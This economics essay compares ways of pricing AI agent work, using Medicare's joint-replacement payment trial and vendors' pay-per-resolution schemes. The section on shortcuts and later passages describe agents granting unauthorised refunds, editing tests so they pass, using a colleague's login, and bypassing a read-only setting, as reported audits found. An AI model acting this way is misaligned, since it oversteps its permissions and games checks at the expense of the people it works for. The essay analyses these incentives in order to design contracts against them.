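A subscriber pays the same fee however many tasks the agent does. If the provider instead charges a fixed price for each task, it earns more for doing more tasks but nothing extra for doing more work on any one of them. Medicare's spending target for hip and knee replacements worked roughly this way. Medicare chose at random which areas had to use it, so researchers could measure its effects unusually well.

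### The joint-replacement trial

Medicare grouped 196 metropolitan areas by population and past spending, randomly chose 75 for the new scheme, and left the other 121 under fee-for-service. It later dropped eight of the 75 because hospitals there had joined an older, voluntary scheme. From April 2016, almost every hospital in the remaining 67 areas had a target for the cost of each operation and the 90 days after discharge.

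Surgeons, nursing facilities and other providers continued to bill Medicare for each service. At the end of the year, Medicare compared the total with the hospital's target and paid the hospital any savings, up to 5% of the target. Hospitals that overspent owed nothing in the first year, but Medicare planned to raise the maximum gain and loss to 20% of the target.

*Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment Program for Lower Extremity Joint Replacement* (Finkelstein, Ji and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 131,000 operations from the program's first year. *Voluntary Regulation* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to September 2017.

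| Outcome per patient | Without the target, first year | Effect of the target, first year | Effect of the target, to September 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharged to a nursing or rehabilitation facility | 33.7% | −2.9 points | −3.4 points |
| Bills from those facilities | $3,871 | −$307 | −$499 |
| All bills | $22,872 | −$453 | −$790 |
| Medicare's spending, including bonuses | $22,872 | +$234 | +$40 |

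Over the longer period, hospitals reduced the bills by about 3%. The first-year fall in total bills and both small increases in the last row could be due to chance. Medicare therefore saved nothing measurable after paying the bonuses. It had set the targets close to what hospitals would have billed anyway, so the hospitals kept the savings.

Earlier studies of hospitals that volunteered for similar schemes reported much larger savings, up to 21% in one health system. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that volunteers may have had lower costs to begin with or been better at cutting them. The trial's first-year incentives were also only about a quarter as strong as the voluntary scheme's.

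The savings don't seem to have harmed patients. Rates of complications, emergency visits and readmissions hardly changed, and hospitals did not switch to healthier patients. Billing records don't show pain or mobility, but surveys cited by Einav and colleagues found that patients in both groups recovered similarly. Hospitals had to meet a quality standard to receive a bonus, but fewer than 9% failed it in the first year, so it probably put little pressure on most of them. The 90-day period may have given them a stronger reason to avoid complications, because if a patient came back with an infected joint, the bills for treating it counted against the hospital's target.

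Hospitals also changed how they treated patients outside the scheme. *Association of Mandatory Bundled Payments for Joint Replacement* (Meyers, Kosar and colleagues, 2019) found that days in facilities fell by 5.6% among the targeted patients and by 2.5% among patients in Medicare Advantage, a set of private plans that the target did not cover. *Randomized trial shows healthcare payment reform has equal-sized spillover effects on patients* (Einav et al., 2020) estimated similar-sized effects in the two groups. A hospital's staff probably don't keep separate discharge habits for each insurer. Similarly, an AI developer can't easily train a shared model to economise for only some of its customers.

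### Why hospitals cut stays in facilities

Medicare had paid a fixed amount for the hospital stay since the 1980s, so hospitals already had a reason to keep its cost down. The stay made up about half of the total bill. The surgery was not optional once the patient and surgeon had agreed on it. Stays in nursing and rehabilitation facilities were expensive, and it is often unclear who needs one. Einav and colleagues cite clinical evidence that patients regain mobility after knee surgery just as well without inpatient rehabilitation.

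Hospitals also influence where their patients go next, and sending a patient home usually takes income from the facility rather than the hospital. The target thus gave hospitals a reason to economise on services that other companies sold. An application vendor that charges by the task and buys tokens from a model developer would have a similar reason to economise on tokens.

### When hospitals could choose

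From 2018, Medicare let hospitals in 33 of the 67 areas leave the scheme, and only 73 of the 279 hospitals there stayed. Hospitals that had cut their bills most were more likely to stay, but so were those whose bills had always been low. A hospital with a target of $25,000 per patient and usual bills of $23,000 could collect the $2,000 difference without changing anything.

Hospitals chose to take part more because their bills were already low than because they could cut them. Usual bills varied widely between hospitals, with a standard deviation of about $5,000, and the targets reflected only part of that variation. Becker's *10 years after CMS’ first mandatory bundled payment model* reports that Medicare lost money on the scheme over its first five years, largely because of the hospitals that had chosen to take part.

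Medicare then redesigned the scheme from October 2021. It removed most of the voluntary participants, based the targets on more recent bills, and adjusted them for each patient's age, poverty and number of medical conditions. CMS's *Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Model Evaluation* (2025), written for the agency that runs Medicare, estimates that the redesigned scheme saved $112.7 million over two years, or about $1,142 per operation. Lower bills account for $975 of that, and most of the rest came from repayments by hospitals that overspent.

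The scheme still worked poorly for difficult cases. Hospitals saved $1,172 on each planned operation but apparently nothing on patients with fractures, whose surgery they could not prepare for. Of the 32 hospitals with the largest repayments per patient in 2023, 27 were safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor patients. *Association of the Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment With Joint Replacement Outcomes* (Kim, Meath and colleagues, 2019) found a similar problem under the original targets. Hospitals with many poor patients cut their spending at least as much as others but were less likely to earn a bonus, because the targets did not account for most of what made their patients expensive.

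Medicare evidently considers the redesigned version a success. CMS (2026) announced in July that most American hospitals will have to join an expanded version from January 2028.

### A fixed price for an agent's task

Within a single task, a provider paid a fixed price has the same incentives as one paid a flat monthly fee. It saves money by avoiding needless work, but also by skipping useful tests.

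Unlike a subscription, a fixed price per task gives the vendor a reason to increase the number of tasks. Suppose a vendor charges $1 per task for work on the invoicing program. It could charge $3 by selling the repair as one task, a set of tests as another, and a note explaining the change as a third. Medicare had less reason to worry about this because a surgeon can't divide one hip replacement into three, and the target did not lead to more operations. Software work is easy to divide, so the buyer needs to define the task by its result, such as correct dates on every Australian invoice, and include any testing in the definition. However, a buyer who writes the definition has an incentive to squeeze a month's work into one task.

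Setting the price is also difficult. If a vendor's price depends on how many tokens its own agent used last year, a wasteful vendor gets a higher price, just as British general practices could raise their budgets by increasing hospital activity beforehand. Medicare initially based a hospital's price two-thirds on its own past bills and one-third on the regional average, then moved to the regional average alone. Basing the price on what several rival agents need for the same kind of task would similarly stop a vendor from raising its price through waste.

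When the price per task is fixed, someone has to bear the extra cost of hard tasks. Suppose half of a company's bug reports cost 20 cents of computing to fix and the other half cost $1.80. At a fixed price of $1.10 per report, a vendor that accepts them all earns an average of 10 cents on each. If it can turn down the hard ones, or have its agent give up on them quickly, it earns 90 cents on each of the easy ones.

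Buyers can select cases too. If they could also buy the same work by the token at twice its cost, they would pay 40 cents for an easy bug and $3.60 for a hard one. A buyer who could tell them apart would send only the hard ones to the fixed-price vendor, which would lose 70 cents on each. In practice both sides predict costs badly, which limits this kind of selection. A large vendor can also easily absorb ordinary variation between runs, which averages out over thousands of tasks. A customer whose old, undocumented code makes every task expensive is harder to protect against. Without an adjustment for difficulty, vendors would either avoid such customers or do less for them, and the experience of the safety-net hospitals suggests that a fair adjustment is hard to design.

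Finally, the contract has to specify who pays for rework. If the date is still wrong and the vendor treats the correction as a new task, it charges another dollar for its own mistake. Medicare's 90-day period worked as a kind of warranty, and an agent vendor could offer one too, but it would help only if it lasted long enough for the buyer to discover the fault. A programmer might notice a wrong invoice date within a day, but a mistake in the end-of-year accounts could stay hidden for months.

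### Payment only for success

A seller paid by result earns nothing if the agent fails, so it has more reason to get the task right. Suppose a successful result is worth V to the buyer and the seller receives R for it. The seller then values success at R + α(V − R), compared with αV if it charges a fixed price regardless of the outcome.

Suppose V is $10, R is $1 and α is 0.2. Payment by result raises the seller's stake in success from $2 to $2.80, still far below the $10 at stake for the buyer. If another attempt costs 50 cents of computing, it is worthwhile for the buyer and seller together when its chance of success is above 5%. The seller would want a chance of about 18% under payment by result and 25% under a fixed price. An agent paid by result may therefore give up on hard cases too early, although not as early as one paid a fixed price.

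Companies mostly use this kind of pricing for customer service, where an agent answers questions from the buyer's customers. Atlassian charges $1 for each resolution, or 85 cents for buyers who order at least 200,000 for the year, according to its *Manage usage for AI agent resolutions*. By default, a buyer can spend up to $25,000 a month on pay-as-you-go resolutions before the agent stops answering directly. Salesforce charges $2, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing*, and the smaller vendor SparrowDesk charges 70 cents.

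These prices are not directly comparable, because vendors differ in what they count as a result. Intercom, which sells an agent called Fin, counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Re:amaze counts any conversation that the agent handles without passing it to a human (*How AI Agent Resolutions Are Counted and Billed*). Zendesk waits until 72 hours have passed without a reply, then has a language model read the conversation to check whether the agent met the request.

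| Vendor | Customer stops replying | Agent passes the case to staff | What settles the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re:amaze | Charge | No charge | Whether a human took over |
| SparrowDesk | Charge after 24 hours | No charge | A time limit |
| Intercom | Charge if the agent had answered | Charge only if the buyer set up that handoff | Intercom's rules |
| Zendesk | Charge after 72 hours if the case passes a check | No charge | Zendesk's language model |
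| Atlassian | Charge if the case passes a check | No charge | Atlassian's language model |
| Salesforce | No charge if the customer leaves unsatisfied | No charge | Salesforce's rules |

### What silence means

A customer who stops replying may have found the answer or given up. If a vendor charges in both cases, an agent that makes customers give up can earn the vendor as much as one that helps them. Suppose 100 people contact a company. A good agent helps 60 of them and passes the other 40 to staff, so the vendor collects 60 fees. Another agent helps the same 60 but makes it hard to reach a person, so 25 give up, 15 get through, and the vendor collects 85 fees.

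Salesforce says it does not charge in such cases. Mansfield, of the advisory firm UpperEdge, writes that negative feedback, a request for a human or an escalation to the service desk cancels the fee. A Salesforce executive told Salesforce Ben, a site about the company's products, that a "clear, deterministic framework" determines what counts. This makes charges predictable, but a fixed rule can use only the signals customers give, and many unhappy customers leave without giving any.

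A language model can detect that an answer didn't address the question, even if the customer never complained. But at both Atlassian and Zendesk, the company that collects the fee also runs the model used to approve it. Suppose an agent closes 10,000 conversations in a month without passing them to staff, at $1 each, and 2,000 of those customers did not get what they needed. If the model misses a quarter of these failures, the buyer pays $500 for them on top of $8,000 for real successes. This can happen without cheating, but the vendor has little financial reason to make its model stricter.

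The buyer can at least check for failures by reading the conversations, whereas a metered customer charged for hidden reasoning cannot read that reasoning. If the buyer read 200 of the 8,500 billed conversations, it would expect to find about a dozen failures, provided they were visible in the text, though some, such as a false statement about a warranty, might not be.

The rules also affect whether an agent asks questions. Intercom doesn't charge if Fin asks the customer to clarify something and gets no reply, but it does charge if Fin guesses and the customer leaves after the answer. Suppose 100 customers ask an ambiguous question, a guess is right for half of them, and half of the others leave without complaint. Guessing then produces 75 fees but helps only 50 customers. If everyone who clarifies gets the right answer, asking helps more customers than guessing when over 50 reply, but it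 produces more fees only when over 75 do. Between those two numbers, Intercom earns more from guessing even though asking would help more customers. This isn't evidence that Intercom has designed Fin to guess, and charging for unanswered questions would create its own problem.

The vendor's responsibility also ends sooner than a hospital's did under Medicare. With SparrowDesk, a customer who writes back after more than 24 hours starts a new conversation, so the company using it can pay twice for the same problem. Zendesk's window is 72 hours, which gives the customer more time to find out that the advice didn't work.

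### Complaints and changed definitions

Buyers objected to these definitions early on. In May 2024, one buyer wrote in the discussion below Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* that the system had counted conversations as resolved when the user had just left. Another said that as long as this continued, "this pricing model has a major flaw". The tiers Zendesk introduced in May 2026 address this complaint fairly directly. If the user goes quiet and the language model does not find a satisfactory answer, the case now counts as a "contained" resolution, and the buyer doesn't pay for it.

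Intercom, by contrast, has broadened its definition. It used to charge only for resolutions, but now it charges for "outcomes", which also include some conversations that Fin passes to a human, as long as the buyer set up the handoff. Intercom reasons that Fin may have collected information and done useful work before a person took over. It also charges $9.99 when Fin qualifies a sales lead, which can mean booking a call or just directing someone to sign up on their own. Intercom charges at most once per conversation, so it can't bill one conversation as several results.

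Charging for planned handoffs moves partly away from payment for finished cases, and some buyers will pay for conversations that used to be free. But it may improve the agent's behaviour. A vendor that loses its fee when the agent hands over a case has a reason to make the agent keep cases that a person should handle. Charging for planned handoffs weakens that reason, although Intercom still earns nothing when its agent, Fin, escalates under the buyer's general rules.

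Salesforce first priced its agents by the conversation, then added credits for each action, and began offering payment by resolution in July 2026. CXM's *Salesforce Unveils Help Agent With Outcome-Based Pricing* reports that the older options remain on sale, along with licences per user. Buyers can therefore choose whichever is cheapest for their own cases, much as hospitals did once Medicare made its target voluntary. A company whose customers ask mostly hard questions would prefer to pay by resolution, since it pays nothing when the agent fails.

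More disputes seem likely. Constellation Research expects "haggling over definitions". In CX Network's *Salesforce launches pay-per-resolution agent*, the consultant Bill Staikos asks who defines "resolved" when a customer gives up, reopens the issue or leaves unhappy. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agents are changing how businesses pay for software*, makes the same point about closed requests. None of these complaints and predictions shows that a vendor has deliberately made an agent evasive to collect more fees.

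### When a shortcut earns the fee

Short unauthorised actions earn a provider almost nothing under usage-based pricing, but payment by result can make them profitable. Suppose a customer demands a $40 refund that only a manager may approve. If the agent refers the request to the manager, a vendor using Atlassian's billing rules earns nothing. If the agent grants the refund itself, the customer says thank you, the vendor earns $1 and the company loses $40. A language model that checks whether the customer got what they asked for would probably approve the $1 charge.

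A coding agent could face the same choice. If the buyer pays when the tests pass, an agent might change the tests, use a colleague's login or unlock a file it should not edit. Stopping to ask could delay or forfeit the whole fee, not just a few cents of revenue. The models that Lim and Neo tested bypassed a read-only setting in most of the audits even without a fee, so a developer that rewarded only the finished result in training might well make this worse.

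Cancelling the fee when the buyer discovers an unauthorised action would not be enough. If the buyer discovers one in ten, the vendor in the refund example keeps its dollar nine times out of ten. To remove the profit, the buyer would have to charge a penalty of at least $9 for each one it found, in addition to cancelling the fee. It would also have to search the agent's actions for violations, because the result alone does not reveal them. (Economists have studied contracts that combine payments and penalties in this way.)

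Technical limits are often simpler. The company in the example could prevent the agent from issuing refunds without approval. A vendor that wants to keep the customer also has reason to avoid a scandal over refunds. Technical limits work less well for open-ended jobs, where the buyer can't list every shortcut in advance.

### When the vendor buys tokens by the meter

A vendor that charges by result pays for the computing. Salesforce Ben points out that Salesforce pays for every token its agent generates, even when users consume many tokens and never reach a resolution. Salesforce Ben's editor, Peter Chittum, argues that the pricing is viable only if those costs stay low and the agent usually succeeds. Vendors therefore have a strong reason to keep agents from using more tokens than they need, though the company that trained the model may still earn money from those extra tokens.

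Suppose a vendor receives $1 for a resolved case and pays a model developer 20 cents for the tokens. If serving those tokens costs the developer 3 cents, in line with Anthropic's average for the first half of 2026, the developer makes 17 cents. If a new version of the model needs twice as many tokens to resolve the same case, the vendor's profit falls from 80 cents to 60, and the developer's rises to 34. The customer whose case is resolved and the company that pays for the resolution would see no difference. Payment by result moves the metered bill from the buyer to the vendor but doesn't change the developer's direct incentive in training.

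When hospitals economised on nursing facilities, some reported building networks of preferred facilities. A vendor can similarly switch to a model that needs fewer tokens. It can also limit the number of steps, send less context with each call and use a cheaper model for simple questions. Vendors handle enough similar cases to measure the cost of each one precisely, which an employer with a few dozen programmers can rarely do. A model developer that wants vendors' business therefore has a reason to train economical models. The strength of this incentive depends on how easily vendors can switch models and how much of the developer's revenue comes from them.

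The vendor may also use too few tokens, because it pays the token price, which is much higher than the cost of producing them. Suppose one more check would use 20 cents' worth of tokens and raise the chance of a resolution by ten percentage points. The vendor would spend 20 cents to gain an average of 10 cents in fees, so it would skip the check. A developer that sold resolutions directly would run the check, because producing the tokens would cost it only 3 cents.

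Selling directly would also give the developer its own reason to train the model to finish cases with fewer tokens, though a weak one if most of its revenue still came from metered customers using the same model. The developer would have a direct interest in whatever the contract counted as a result, so a careless definition could affect the model's training as well as the settings of one vendor's agent.

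## Contracts that divide the risk between user and provider

Under metered pricing, the user pays for all of an agent's extra work. The provider pays for it if the contract sets a flat fee, a fixed price per task, or payment by result. A contract can also split the cost between them, and it can include terms on inspecting the work, ending the agreement early, or choosing the provider by auction.

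### Paying part of the provider's costs

In 1983 Medicare began paying hospitals a fixed amount for each stay, based on the diagnosis. Ellis and McGuire (1986), in *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement*, argued that this went too far. In their model, a doctor weighs the hospital's profit against the benefit to a fully insured patient. If Medicare reimburses all costs, the hospital's profit is zero whatever the doctor orders, so the doctor keeps ordering care until more of it would do the patient no good. If Medicare pays a fixed amount, a doctor who gives the patient's benefit less weight than the hospital's profit orders too little care, just as an AI provider that charges a flat fee does too little work.

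Their solution was a smaller fixed amount plus a share, s, of the hospital's costs. For an AI agent with idle capacity, another million tokens would then cost the provider (1 − s)c, and the provider would stop where:

αB′(x) = (1 − s)c

The social optimum is where B′(x) = c, so the provider chooses it if s = 1 − α. A provider with an α of 0.8 should be reimbursed for 20% of its costs, and one with an α of 0.2 should be reimbursed for 80%.

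In the earlier worked example, a million tokens cost $2 to produce, and a flat-fee provider with an α of 0.2 stopped after 1 million. If the buyer reimburses 80% of the cost, the provider pays 40 cents per million and continues to 9 million, the social optimum. The buyer can lower the fixed fee to offset the reimbursement.

Splitting the cost also gives the vendor less reason to turn away hard cases, because it loses less on them. In the earlier example of easy and hard bug reports, a vendor with a fixed price of $1.10 earned 90 cents on each easy bug and lost 70 cents on each hard one. If the buyer instead pays 60 cents plus half the cost, the vendor earns 50 cents on an easy bug and loses 30 cents on a hard one, and its average profit is still 10 cents per bug. The health economist Newhouse describes this as a trade-off between efficiency and selection, which depends on how much of the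 cost the provider bears.

Medicare's system already included a little cost sharing. For unusually long stays, it paid about 60% of the average daily cost for each day beyond a cutoff. Ellis and McGuire pointed out that this affected few stays, so it reduced hospitals' risk more than it changed their behaviour. A similar clause could cover the rare agent task that turns out far harder than expected.

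### Mixed payment in the laboratory

In *The Effects of Introducing Mixed Payment Systems for Physicians*, Brosig-Koch and colleagues tested mixed payment on students who played doctors. In the main experiment, 126 students treated nine imaginary patients under either fee-for-service or capitation, then treated the same patients under a mix of the two. Each patient needed three, five or seven services, and the average was five.

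| Fee per service (points) | Fixed payment (points) | Most profitable number of services | Average number provided | Share of possible patient benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 10 | 7.11 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 3.6 | 8 | 6.92 | 74% |
| 1.2 | 6.4 | 6 | 5.50 | 91% |
| 0.8 | 8.4 | 4 | 4.67 | 94% |
| 0.4 | 9.6 | 2 | 3.66 | 80% |
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 3.33 | 78% |

The two middle mixtures worked much better than either extreme, while the other two helped only a little. No mixture eliminated the errors. The researchers also knew how much care the patients needed, so they could set payments that made roughly that amount the most profitable. An employer that buys agent work rarely knows how many steps a task needs, so it could easily set payments that make too many or too few steps the most profitable.

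### Why the right share is hard to find

To apply the rule s = 1 − α, the buyer must know α. Ellis and McGuire suggest estimating it by comparing two responses. In their model, if an informed buyer would use 1 million fewer tokens when the price rose by a dollar, a provider with an α of 0.5 would supply 2 million more when its reimbursement rose by a dollar. Dividing the buyer's response by the provider's gives α. But few users of agents know what extra work is worth, so the informed buyer's response is hard to measure. A company that has run thousands of similar jobs at different effort settings could probably make a rough estimate.

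Misjudging α in either direction costs money. If the user thinks α is 0.8 and reimburses 20% of costs, but α is really 0.5, the provider stops at 5.25 million tokens. That is too early, but better than the 4 million it would choose under a flat fee. If the user thinks α is 0.5 and reimburses half, but α is really 0.8, the provider continues to 15 million tokens. Together they get $25.45, less than the $27.59 they would get under a flat fee. A user who is unsure of α should therefore probably start by reimbursing a small share of costs.

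The right share can also differ within a task. A provider might have an α of 0.8 for the corrected invoice date, which the programmer will see, and 0.2 for tests that nobody will notice. The buyer could reimburse testing more generously than editing, but then the provider would have a reason to label more steps as tests. Ellis and McGuire also allow α to vary with the amount of care and the hospital's profit.

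Most developers sell the same model under several kinds of contract, so a well-designed contract that accounts for 2% of a developer's revenue will probably have little effect on how the developer trains its model. *Regulating providers' reimbursement in a mixed market for health care* extends Ellis and McGuire's model to a similar case, doctors who treat both public and private patients.

### A share of the result's value

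Payment by result avoids the need to measure the provider's costs, but the size of the payment determines how much work the agent does. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) calculates the amount for a provider that cares only about profit.

Suppose the chance of success after x million tokens is M(1 − e^(−kx)). M is the highest chance the model can reach, and k is how quickly it gets there. Success is worth v dollars to the user, who pays the provider a share φ of that value. The provider then chooses x to make the following as large as possible:

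φvM(1 − e^(−kx)) − cx

Another million tokens raises expected revenue at the rate φvMk·e^(−kx) and costs c. Setting the two equal gives:

x = (1/k) ln(φvMk/c)

Suppose v is $20, M is 0.9, k is 0.5 and c is $2, so that vMk/c is 4.5. If φ is below 1/4.5, or about 0.22, even the first tokens cost more than they bring in, so the agent does nothing.

| Provider's share (φ) | Tokens (millions) | Chance of success | User's gain | Provider's profit | Gain and profit together |
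|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.47 | 1.5 | 48% | $5.03 | $1.48 | $6.51 |
| 0.50 | 1.6 | 50% | $5.00 | $1.76 | $6.76 |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 70% | $0 | $7.98 | $7.98 |

The best share for the user is the square root of c/(vMk), which here is 0.47. A larger share would buy more work, but the user would also pay more for successes it would have had anyway. The user therefore knowingly accepts too little work, and the combined gain of user and provider is almost a fifth smaller than it could be.

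The user would get the full 3 million tokens only by letting the provider keep the whole value of the result. Economists call this "selling the firm", because the user could then charge the provider up to $7.98 in advance for the right to do the task. Few AI companies would agree to that. Adding a fixed fee from the user to the provider wouldn't make the agent do more, since the provider keeps the fee however little the agent does. A provider with a positive α would do somewhat more. With an α of 0.2 and a share of 0.47, it would use 1.9 million tokens instead of 1.5 million.

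This is Sreenivas and Larson's simplest case, in which the provider has one model and every token raises the chance of success. Their fuller version also includes the tokens a reasoning model uses before it has any chance of a correct answer. If the model needs half a million of these, the provider spends $1 before it can succeed. The provider still uses the same number of tokens after that, so at a share of 0.5 the total rises from 1.6 million to 2.1 million. But the minimum share at which the provider will accept the task also rises, from about 0.22 to about 0.42.

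In the fuller model, the provider also secretly chooses between a cheap model and a stronger, more expensive one. As its share rises, it may suddenly switch to the stronger model. Sreenivas and Larson calibrated this with small open models. For two Llama models answering competition mathematics problems, they set the larger model's cost per token at four times the smaller one's. Their theory predicted a switch at a share of 0.37, and a learning program that played the provider switched at 0.41. Because they chose most of the costs to make a switch occur, these numbers are not estimates for real services. The results do show that a user who offers slightly too little may get a weaker model as well as less work.

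### When checking the result costs money

The example so far assumes that the user learns for free whether the agent succeeded. A fixed cost of checking would not change the best share in the example, but if it exceeded $5.03 per task, the user would do better not to use the agent.

The cost of inspection can cancel the whole benefit of a contract. Suppose a careful model costs the provider $1 more than a careless one and produces a result worth $2, while the careless one's result is worth nothing. If the user can tell them apart only with a $1 inspection, the user pays $1 for the work and $1 for the inspection, and gains nothing.

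Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, propose a contract in which the user starts with a cheap, imprecise check and pays for a better one only after certain results. They calculated the best contract of this kind for a provider that secretly chooses between GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o to answer general questions. The cheap check was whether the answer was longer than 250 characters. The expensive check was a human comparison with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo, and an answer that won was worth $2 to the user.

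Under the best contract, the user inspected only short answers. The user paid 47 cents for a short answer that won the comparison and 3 cents for a long answer without inspecting it. This made GPT-4o the provider's most profitable choice and left the user with $1.00 per answer, 14% more than the best contract without the two stages. Inspecting short answers was worthwhile because GPT-4o mini, the cheapest model, tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o. The provider in this study could choose only the model, but a real provider that knew the rule could also change the length of its answers.

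The study also covered coding tasks, with two tests as the cheap check and eight more as the expensive one. When tests cost little, the best contract paid for the extra ones only if the code had passed both initial tests. At a higher cost, it paid for them only if the code had failed both, presumably because a strong model rarely fails both. At a still higher cost, it never paid for them.

Checking at random can also save money, up to a point. Suppose an agent saves its provider 20 cents by skipping some tests, and reading the agent's log to find out costs the user $5. If the user reads one log in ten, inspection costs 50 cents per task, and the provider must stand to lose at least $2 if caught. If the user reads one in a thousand, inspection costs half a cent per task, but the provider must stand to lose at least $200. The user could in theory keep lowering the cost by reading fewer logs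 and raising the penalty, but no provider would risk $200 on a 75-cent repair. If the user can withhold only a $1 fee, the user must read one log in five, which costs $1 per task, more than the repair itself.

Saig and colleagues show that this problem has a workable solution if inspection can only reduce the payment. In that case, random inspection is always at least as good for the user as a fixed inspection rule, and sometimes better.

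Their contracts base payment on the quality of the output. A user who wants to discourage overreach would also have to inspect the agent's actions, because the user can't tell from a correct invoice date that the agent used a colleague's login to change it.

### When the user can leave

Customers' freedom to leave puts pressure on a wasteful provider, but it can also undermine contracts that reward good results. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies a provider that can secretly send requests to a cheaper model.

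If the user pays for each successful task and leaves after the first success, the provider receives one payment whichever model it uses. A cheaper model may need more attempts but can still cost less overall. On a set of coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost 3.4 times as much to run. At those rates, a success with Sonnet would cost just over a third as much as one with Opus. If the user doesn't mind waiting for extra attempts, Sonnet may be the better choice. The contract fails when delays or wrong answers are expensive for the user.

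If a contract has the user pay a large sum only when every task succeeds, a user who leaves after the first failure never pays, so the provider has no reason to use the expensive model. A fixed payment per task, whatever the result, always rewards the provider for using the cheaper model.

Velasevic and colleagues propose instead that the user pay an agreed sum on leaving, provided that the record fits the better model at least as well as the cheaper one. With Opus and Sonnet, the score would start at 1 and be multiplied by 0.50/0.61, or about 0.82, after each success and by 0.50/0.39, or about 1.28, after each failure. The user pays if the final score is 1 or less. A user who left after one success and one failure would pay nothing, because the score would be 1.05. A second success would lower it to 0.86, and the user would then owe the full sum.

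Under this rule, an honest provider using Opus goes unpaid 39% of the time if the user leaves after one task. A higher cutoff would protect the provider better but would require a larger payment. Any cutoff above 1.28 would be too high here, because a user who left after one task would always have to pay, even if the provider had used Sonnet. The parties could reduce the problem by scoring a month of tasks together, so that one unlucky failure matters less.

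The method normally requires both models' success rates, but one version needs only the rate the provider has promised. The method also assumes that the buyer has enough bargaining power to impose unusual terms. A large bank might have that power, but a company with a few dozen programmers probably does not.

### An auction for each kind of task

Artola Velasco and colleagues address excess computation with a reverse auction, in which sellers compete for a buyer. The user gives a platform some typical queries. Each provider runs them, then states the quality it can deliver and its price. The platform chooses the provider that offers the most net value, which is the dollar value of its quality minus its price. The user pays the dollar value of the winner's quality minus the second-best provider's net value.

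In the earlier example with two providers, the user valued each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. Provider 1's best offer is 70% accuracy at its cost of 25 cents, for a net value of $1.15. Provider 2's best offer is 50% accuracy at its cost of 50 cents, for a net value of 50 cents. Provider 1 wins and receives 90 cents, which is the $1.40 that 70% accuracy is worth to the user minus Provider 2's net value of 50 cents.

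Provider 1 can't increase this payment by quoting a higher price, and it has no reason to add computation that isn't worth its cost. The auction therefore removes the 35 cents of waste. In this example, though, the provider takes all of the savings, as its profit rises from 25 cents to 65 while the user's net gain falls from 55 cents to 50.

In a simulated school mathematics market with nine providers, the auction cut the number of answers generated per question from 16 to two. Users gained 29%, and providers' profit fell by 28%. In a simulated market with three reasoning models, users gained only 2.8% and profit tripled, because the winner had less competition.

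The auction works only if the quality estimates are true. Suppose Provider 2 claimed 95% accuracy at a price of 50 cents. It would appear to offer $1.40 of net value and would win, even though it could deliver only 50% accuracy at that cost. Artola Velasco and colleagues propose that the platform test some of the winner's answers and base the payment on the quality it finds. The payment would be the $1.00 that Provider 2's answers are worth minus the $1.15 of net value that Provider 1 offered, so Provider 2 would owe 15 cents on top of its 50-cent cost. Under this rule, honest estimates are always at least as profitable as false ones, provided the platform can collect what a provider owes.

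Collusion is harder to prevent. If Provider 2 agreed to make a worthless offer, the user would pay Provider 1 the full $1.40 and gain nothing. The platform also needs a reliable measure of quality, so the auction would suit a backlog of bugs with good tests better than office work where every job is different. If the measure left out overreach, an agent that passed the tests by unlocking a protected file would score as well as one that asked for permission first.

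### A fee plus tokens at cost

*How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026) describes three plans that a profit-seeking AI company might offer. Customers can buy credits in advance, commit to a minimum spend in return for cheaper tokens, or pay a two-part tariff of a subscription fee plus a price per token. In *The Economics of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin show that, under certain assumptions, a monopolist maximises profit by charging for access to a budget with which customers can buy tokens at cost.

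In their model, the buyer decides how to use the tokens. With an agent, the seller's AI model mostly decides, but selling tokens at cost can still work well. Under metered pricing, the provider stops where B′(x) = p − (p − c − λ)/α. If p equals c + λ, the last term is zero, and the provider chooses the social optimum for any α above zero. At that price, it earns nothing from extra tokens, so even slight concern for the user is enough.

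In the worked example, the user could pay an $18 fee plus $2 per million tokens. For 9 million tokens the total would be $36, the same as at the metered price of $4 per million, but the provider would stop at 9 million instead of continuing to 12.3 million or more.

This result is more generous to the provider than Ellis and McGuire's rule, which reimburses only part of the cost. The two differ because in Ellis and McGuire's model the patient pays nothing and the doctor doesn't count the bill as a harm. An AI company might behave the same way if it tried to please the employee who makes the request and ignored the employer who pays. If tokens were priced at cost, its agent would then keep working as long as the work had any benefit. The right token price in that case is (1 − α)c. *Optimal payment systems for health services* (Ellis and McGuire, 1990) treats what the patient pays and what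 the provider receives as two separate instruments. An employer could use both by charging each department for its agents' work, regardless of what it had agreed to pay the provider.

The token price also has to be accurate, especially if the provider cares little about its users. If the price is 10% above cost, a provider with an α of 0.8 chooses 9.3 million tokens, close to the optimum, but one with an α of 0.2 chooses 15.7 million.

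Anthropic's business plan has the form of a two-part tariff, with a seat fee and a charge for every token, but its token prices in the first half of 2026 were far above cost unless capacity was very scarce. Serving cost was about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. To remove its incentive to induce demand from a customer who now spends $100 a month on tokens, Anthropic would have to charge a fixed monthly fee of about $85 and sell the same tokens for $15. Customers who use agents only occasionally would need a plan with a lower fee. A wallet of credits limits how much a customer can lose but leaves the margin on each token unchanged.

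### Price ceilings

A provider could also quote a maximum price before starting, charge by the token up to that ceiling, and bear any further cost itself. Suppose the ceiling is $16, enough for 4 million tokens at $4 per million. A provider with an α of 0.2 stops at the ceiling, whereas under a flat fee it would have stopped after 1 million. A provider with an α of 0.8 continues to 7 million at its own expense, because it values the improvement more than the computing costs. With a $36 ceiling, both providers stop at 9 million tokens, the social optimum.

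These results depend on setting the right ceiling for the task. If a task is easy, an inconsiderate provider still has a reason to use the whole amount. The provider also usually knows more about the cost than the user, and would prefer to quote a high ceiling. An honest quote would still need a wide safety margin, because forecasts like Smékal's have large errors even after a trial run.

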